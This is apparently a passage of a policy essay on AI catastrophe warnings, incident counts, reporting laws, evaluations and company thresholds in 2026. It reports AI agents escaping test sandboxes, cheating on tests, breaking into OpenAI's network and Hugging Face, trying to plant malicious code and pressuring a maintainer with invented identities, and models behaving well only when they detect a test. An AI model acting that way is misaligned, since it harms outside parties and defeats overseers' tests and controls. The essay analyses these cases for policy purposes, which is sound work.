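Critics also complain that warnings help AI companies sell their products. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors will pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to end civilization, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are hoping for enormous stock market listings. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt," but Serazio replies that a sincere warning can still work as advertising.

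That may be true, but it makes the charge hard to test and doesn't show whether the danger is real. If the warnings are advertising, they should help the companies, but in September it was doubtful that they did. Axios described the AI labs as "in full panic" over public dislike of AI and the risk that both parties would rush to slow it down. Companies that use fear to sell usually direct it at a competitor's product, as Thomas Edison did when he campaigned against alternating current. A large company could still gain from safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford, so there is some reason to be suspicious when executives ask for regulation. It is harder to see how a researcher helps his employer by quitting and accusing it of recklessness.

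The suspicion matters even if it is wrong, because people judge a warning partly by who gives it. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought the AI leaders who issued warnings believed what they said. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of five countries in which 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

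Ball's broader criticism is that the industry has taught journalists to treat the people who build AI as the authorities on what it will do, so an interviewer who hears a figure like 10% can only gasp. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, since few reporters seem to have asked how Hubinger arrived at his number. But Ball's article also describes the idea of extinction as a story that the industry imposed, and the idea is older than the industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later.

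### Has anyone cried wolf?

In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end. The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

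OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is a poor example of a failed prophecy, because it was about misuse, not catastrophe. The warning was arguably early rather than wrong, since people later used much better models to produce spam and fake news.

Campaigners have sometimes made the accusation easier to make. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict audits for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released larger models without disaster. A group can propose a rule without predicting a catastrophe, because by the cost-loss rule a precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. But someone who remembers only that experts wanted to restrict a harmless model may not distinguish the two.

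Most of the well-known warnings can't have been proved wrong yet, because their dates haven't arrived. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. Hubinger's estimate is even harder to refute, because he gave humanity up to a 90% chance of surviving the decade. Mueller complains about this kind of forecast.

Amodei took a bigger risk with his credibility when he said that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. He made the warning conditional on companies not doing more about safety, so a year without a takeover would not prove him wrong. After programmers repaired computers in time for January 1, 2000, many people concluded that the millennium bug had never been a serious problem. If the internet is still working normally in September 2027, many people will probably remember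 Amodei's warning as a false alarm too, even if the safeguards he asked for prevented a takeover.

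## AI incident reports and evaluation results

Nobody can check Amodei's forecast before 2027, but people can already examine cases in which AI has done harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive compiled mostly from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

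The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a much larger list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software searches the news for "incidents", in which AI did harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The list grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 25 a day.

### Why the counts keep rising

These counts depend on how much harm AI does and on how much of it people report:

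$$\text{reported incidents}=\text{incidents}\times\text{share that people report}$$

The AI Incident Database grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but we can't tell from the total how much of that growth came from more incidents and how much from a higher chance that each one was recorded. An increase of about 25% in both would be enough to produce it, because 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.56.

Editors' interests also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos about an election there, searched the local press and worked backward. Other entries describe old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton therefore warns readers not to treat these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

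The software for the OECD's list counts some warnings as hazards. Of eight entries dated December 5, five were hazards, and one of those was a warning by the investor Jaan Tallinn that AI could cause human extinction. More public warnings can therefore raise the total even if AI harms nobody, and anyone who cites the total to support the warnings is partly using the warnings as evidence for themselves. The software also created two entries for a single fall in the price of Bitcoin.

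More incident reports don't necessarily mean more attention. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so other stories about AI must have grown faster. Attention also shifts between kinds of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some make up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others rise and fall. The harm in a theme may be as great as before even when its coverage falls.

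Few of these incidents are directly relevant to catastrophe. Atherton put 27 of the 148 entries under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and 11 under AI agents and cybersecurity. A total counts a fake photograph of a lost puppy the same as an AI system that breaks into a company. An official who wants to know whether the danger of catastrophe has changed would learn more from a severity scale, like the one for nuclear accidents, or from reading the 11 cases on agents and cybersecurity.

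### Who has to report what

News reports miss incidents that companies keep to themselves, so several governments now require companies to report the serious ones.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, for "serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
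| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models, for "critical safety incidents" | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, for the same kind of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California can penalize large developers up to $1 million per violation of its law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

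California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

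In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and gained access to another company's systems. A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The legal research group LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the state laws required a report. OpenAI once fought SB 53 but now wants California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By comparison, American pilots can report a close call even when nobody was hurt.

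The public has seen very little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor can read them, but companies may have trade secrets removed first. The state will begin publishing its own summary in 2027. So far, people have learned about the most serious AI incidents of 2026 mainly because the organizations involved chose to disclose them.

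### Two tests that went wrong in July

While OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had already found the answers, so the break-in did not raise their scores. About 1,200 agents found a message board that others had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

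OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and let testing resume. But the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI recognized the larger problem only after a security alert on July 19, at least seven weeks after the first observation. This is a good example of Karl Deutsch's point that attention involves more than noticing.

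The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident on July 28. In 10 of 122 runs of a hard cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

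The institute said its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior. Some agents wrongly believed the task had no permitted solution, which may have led them to try other methods. But others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The 10 runs out of 122 are therefore some evidence about the models themselves, but they don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use.

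| | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | A private company | A government body |
| Known harm | Agents took credentials and some private data from another company | None |
| Public disclosure | July 21, two days after the alert | By August 6, within nine days of the test |
| Official response | Bills, letters and a hearing in the United States, and an EU inquiry | The institute investigated and plans to monitor future tests as they run |

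American politicians reacted quickly to OpenAI's disclosure. By July 23 the White House was monitoring the incident, and members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" and a separate bill to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On August 3 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

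Congress had less success getting information. On August 10, 29 members asked OpenAI for its logs of the incident, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about three break-ins by its Claude models, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. Both companies replied, but on September 2 the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), who had led the request, called OpenAI's answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs. A letter from 29 members has no legal force, unlike a committee subpoena.

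The EU moved later but had legal powers. Its AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. In December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These could open five months after the incident, when a news story would usually have been forgotten. They may still fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests.

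The UK institute had to investigate its own test. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The same objection applies to a government body, although the institute did admit its part in the problem.

### Do governments need a warning shot?

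OpenAI calls its July incident a "warning shot", a harmful but limited event that shows a larger danger is real. Three state legislators used the same phrase in September when they asked AI companies for a joint safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect governments to accept strict and costly rules only after such an event.

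Plenty of history supports them. The United States set up its aviation reporting system after an airliner crash, and Californians paid for flood control after Hurricane Katrina. People who have seen some harm don't have to be persuaded that it is possible. A disaster can also break a political deadlock, because opponents of a new rule have to explain themselves to victims.

Disasters don't reliably produce reform. Congress rejected two large preparedness plans even after COVID-19. Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist quoted in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), says the size of a shock may matter less than its timing, the media's reaction and any accompanying shocks. An event that alarms experts may mean nothing to a minister who doesn't already know what such an event indicates, or who doesn't know how to respond.

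Some campaigners also object to waiting for a disaster before acting on AI. Politicians could wait in most fields because the disaster would not kill them, they argue, but an AI catastrophe might kill everyone. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had built one. This comparison also counts against their argument, because the governments that took nuclear weapons most seriously responded by building them.

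The strongest reason not to wait is that a warning shot may not come in time. Suppose that a share *q* of serious AI incidents are limited and the rest are catastrophic, and that governments act only after *k* limited ones. If incidents are independent, the chance that they act before a catastrophe is

$$q^{k}$$

If nine in ten serious incidents are limited and governments act after one, the chance that they act before a catastrophe is 90%. If they need three incidents, it falls to 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance also falls if more capable systems make each incident more likely to be catastrophic. Nobody knows the real proportion of limited incidents, but a government that needs several warnings runs a greater risk than one that needs only one.

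The July incident is an early test of the theory, with mixed results so far. It got politicians' attention within two days, although it killed no one. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act probably started before the incident. Polls showed no comparable change in public opinion. The incident will be a turning point only if lasting rules follow, though the nonprofit Public Citizen already called it a "historic inflection point" in *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*.

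### When incidents start to seem normal

Small incidents could also make people comfortable with the danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because those shuttles came home safely, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. People in near-miss experiments make a similar mistake when they treat a lucky escape as a success.

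AI companies may face the same risk. OpenAI says that models have long found unintended ways to score well on tests, mostly through simple shortcuts. During one training run behind the July incident, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and looked for hidden files. Staff who see cheating every day may struggle to notice when it becomes dangerous. However, OpenAI has said publicly that information failed to reach the right people, and there is no direct evidence that staff saw the behavior and dismissed it.

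Similar disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic reported its three cases on July 30, according to MeriTalk, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. The letter to Anthropic had seven fewer signers than the letter to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that politicians were getting used to such news, because members sent both letters on the same day and OpenAI's incident was larger.

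Repetition had the opposite effect on specialists. The UK institute considered its own incident together with those at OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that they pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". Three strange results are less likely than one to be a fluke. Whether repeated incidents cause alarm or boredom may therefore depend on whether someone has the job of considering them together.

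### How test results reach officials

Evaluations are supposed to reveal dangers before incidents occur. Testers may ask a model to find security flaws or answer questions about dangerous biology, or they may check whether it deceives people or resists control. Officials learn the results in three main ways.

Companies publish many of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its risks and the tests behind those judgments. System cards come out quickly and contain details that outsiders could not otherwise get. But the company chooses the tests and has a product to sell, and few ministers have time to read a long technical document for each new model.

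Government institutes can test AI models themselves. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public over fears that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The Star reports that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. The UK's AI minister then said publicly that Mythos was the most capable model the institute had tested for cyberattacks. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Treasury arranged to meet the following week to discuss the threat to finance.

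The institute could still do this work because it had survived a loss of political interest. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how governments turned from AI's risks to its economic benefits. In 2025, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Both institutes survived, as Downs would have expected of organizations that governments create during an alarm.

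The third way is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The report saves officials from judging hundreds of separate studies. It makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps experts and governments with different politics accept it. But research on warnings suggests that officials respond better when they hear what they can do, so someone else has to give them that advice.

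Bengio's team published an update to its annual report in October 2025 because it thought the field was moving too quickly to wait a year. The update kept the evidence current but gave officials another document to read.

### Company thresholds as triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have decided in advance what they will do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. Each defines levels of ability, for example in hacking or in helping people make biological weapons. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Mengesha thinks these policies set firm rules on who decides and what they must document.

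Reaching a threshold can lead a company to act. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until security improved, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than a month earlier, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for caution.

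Three centers independently calculate the impact odds used in the 1% rule for asteroids, but an AI company writes its own threshold, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has passed and can change the rule. Mengesha points out that Anthropic allows itself to weaken its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them. That is understandable in a race, but it means that one company's carelessness can lead a more careful company to loosen its rules.

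Mengesha's main concern is that nobody has agreed on how governments, cloud providers and other companies should respond if a model passes a dangerous threshold. They may be discussing it for the first time when that happens. This matters because, in experiments on climate cooperation, players who don't know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing enough to avoid it, even though all of them would prefer to cooperate.

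Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority in charge could then find gaps and contradictions before an emergency. Companies have reasons to resist, since a published plan limits a company's freedom and shows competitors what the company would give up. Badly chosen triggers can also cause false alarms, which Mengesha warns erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, although experiments have found only a small cry-wolf effect.

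### From Mythos to the export controls

The US government's actions in June 2026 are the clearest case so far in which officials may have responded to a model's capabilities before any disaster occurred. The order of events is well documented, but why officials acted is less certain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos, and the UK institute publishes its results | Whether the institute's tests or Anthropic's own announcement did more to alarm governments |
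| June | President Trump signs an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release | That Mythos prompted the order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models | Which test result, if any, led to the decision |
| July 1 | The models become available again | What had changed in the meantime |

The executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system anyway. In addition to the action against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI initially did.

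Mythos plausibly contributed to the executive order. Bracy links governments' renewed interest in AI risks to the model, and the order dealt with the cybersecurity dangers that Mythos had made prominent. But the close match in time and subject doesn't prove that Mythos led to the order, and the administration had other reasons to want early access to the most powerful American models.

The reasons for the export-control action are harder to judge because the government has not published a standard that others could check. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI were "haphazard" and that its standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In early November, the administration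 was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

The June decision can't count as the result of a trigger because no standard has been published. A company can't tell which evaluation result would lead the government to withdraw a model, and the public can't tell whether officials overreacted or acted too late. Secrecy may be justified for details that would help hackers, but it is harder to justify for the general rule.

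Public pressure is unlikely to explain what happened. In June, hardly any Americans told Gallup that AI was the country's main problem, and the uproar over Coxon's resignation came three months later. A few officials apparently used powers they already had, much as supporters of the Nunn-Lugar program did. They could reverse themselves just as easily, and did within three weeks.

### A sudden jump in ability

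In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

That doubt matters because a sudden jump in scores could leave a company no time to prepare. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, and a company plans to start preparing when a model scores 60. If scores rise 10 points with each new model, from 50 to 60, 70 and 80, the company has two generations in which to prepare. If one model jumps from 50 to 85, it passes both thresholds at once. The company can still refuse to release the model, but it has already built it, and thieves could steal it.

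Tests revealed Mythos's hacking ability before the public could use the model, which gave governments and software companies some time to prepare. But the UK institute could test the model only once it existed. Lower thresholds would give more notice but also cause more false alarms.

Tests can also miss an ability or tendency that a model already has. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, according to Transformer. A model that behaves well only because it detects a test would produce a misleadingly reassuring result. Testers can make the setting more realistic, but including the live internet can cause problems, as the UK institute found in July.

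Much of the current system is also designed as if the danger begins when a company releases a model. The American framework gives officials access up to 30 days before release, and system cards usually appear on the day of release. But an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.
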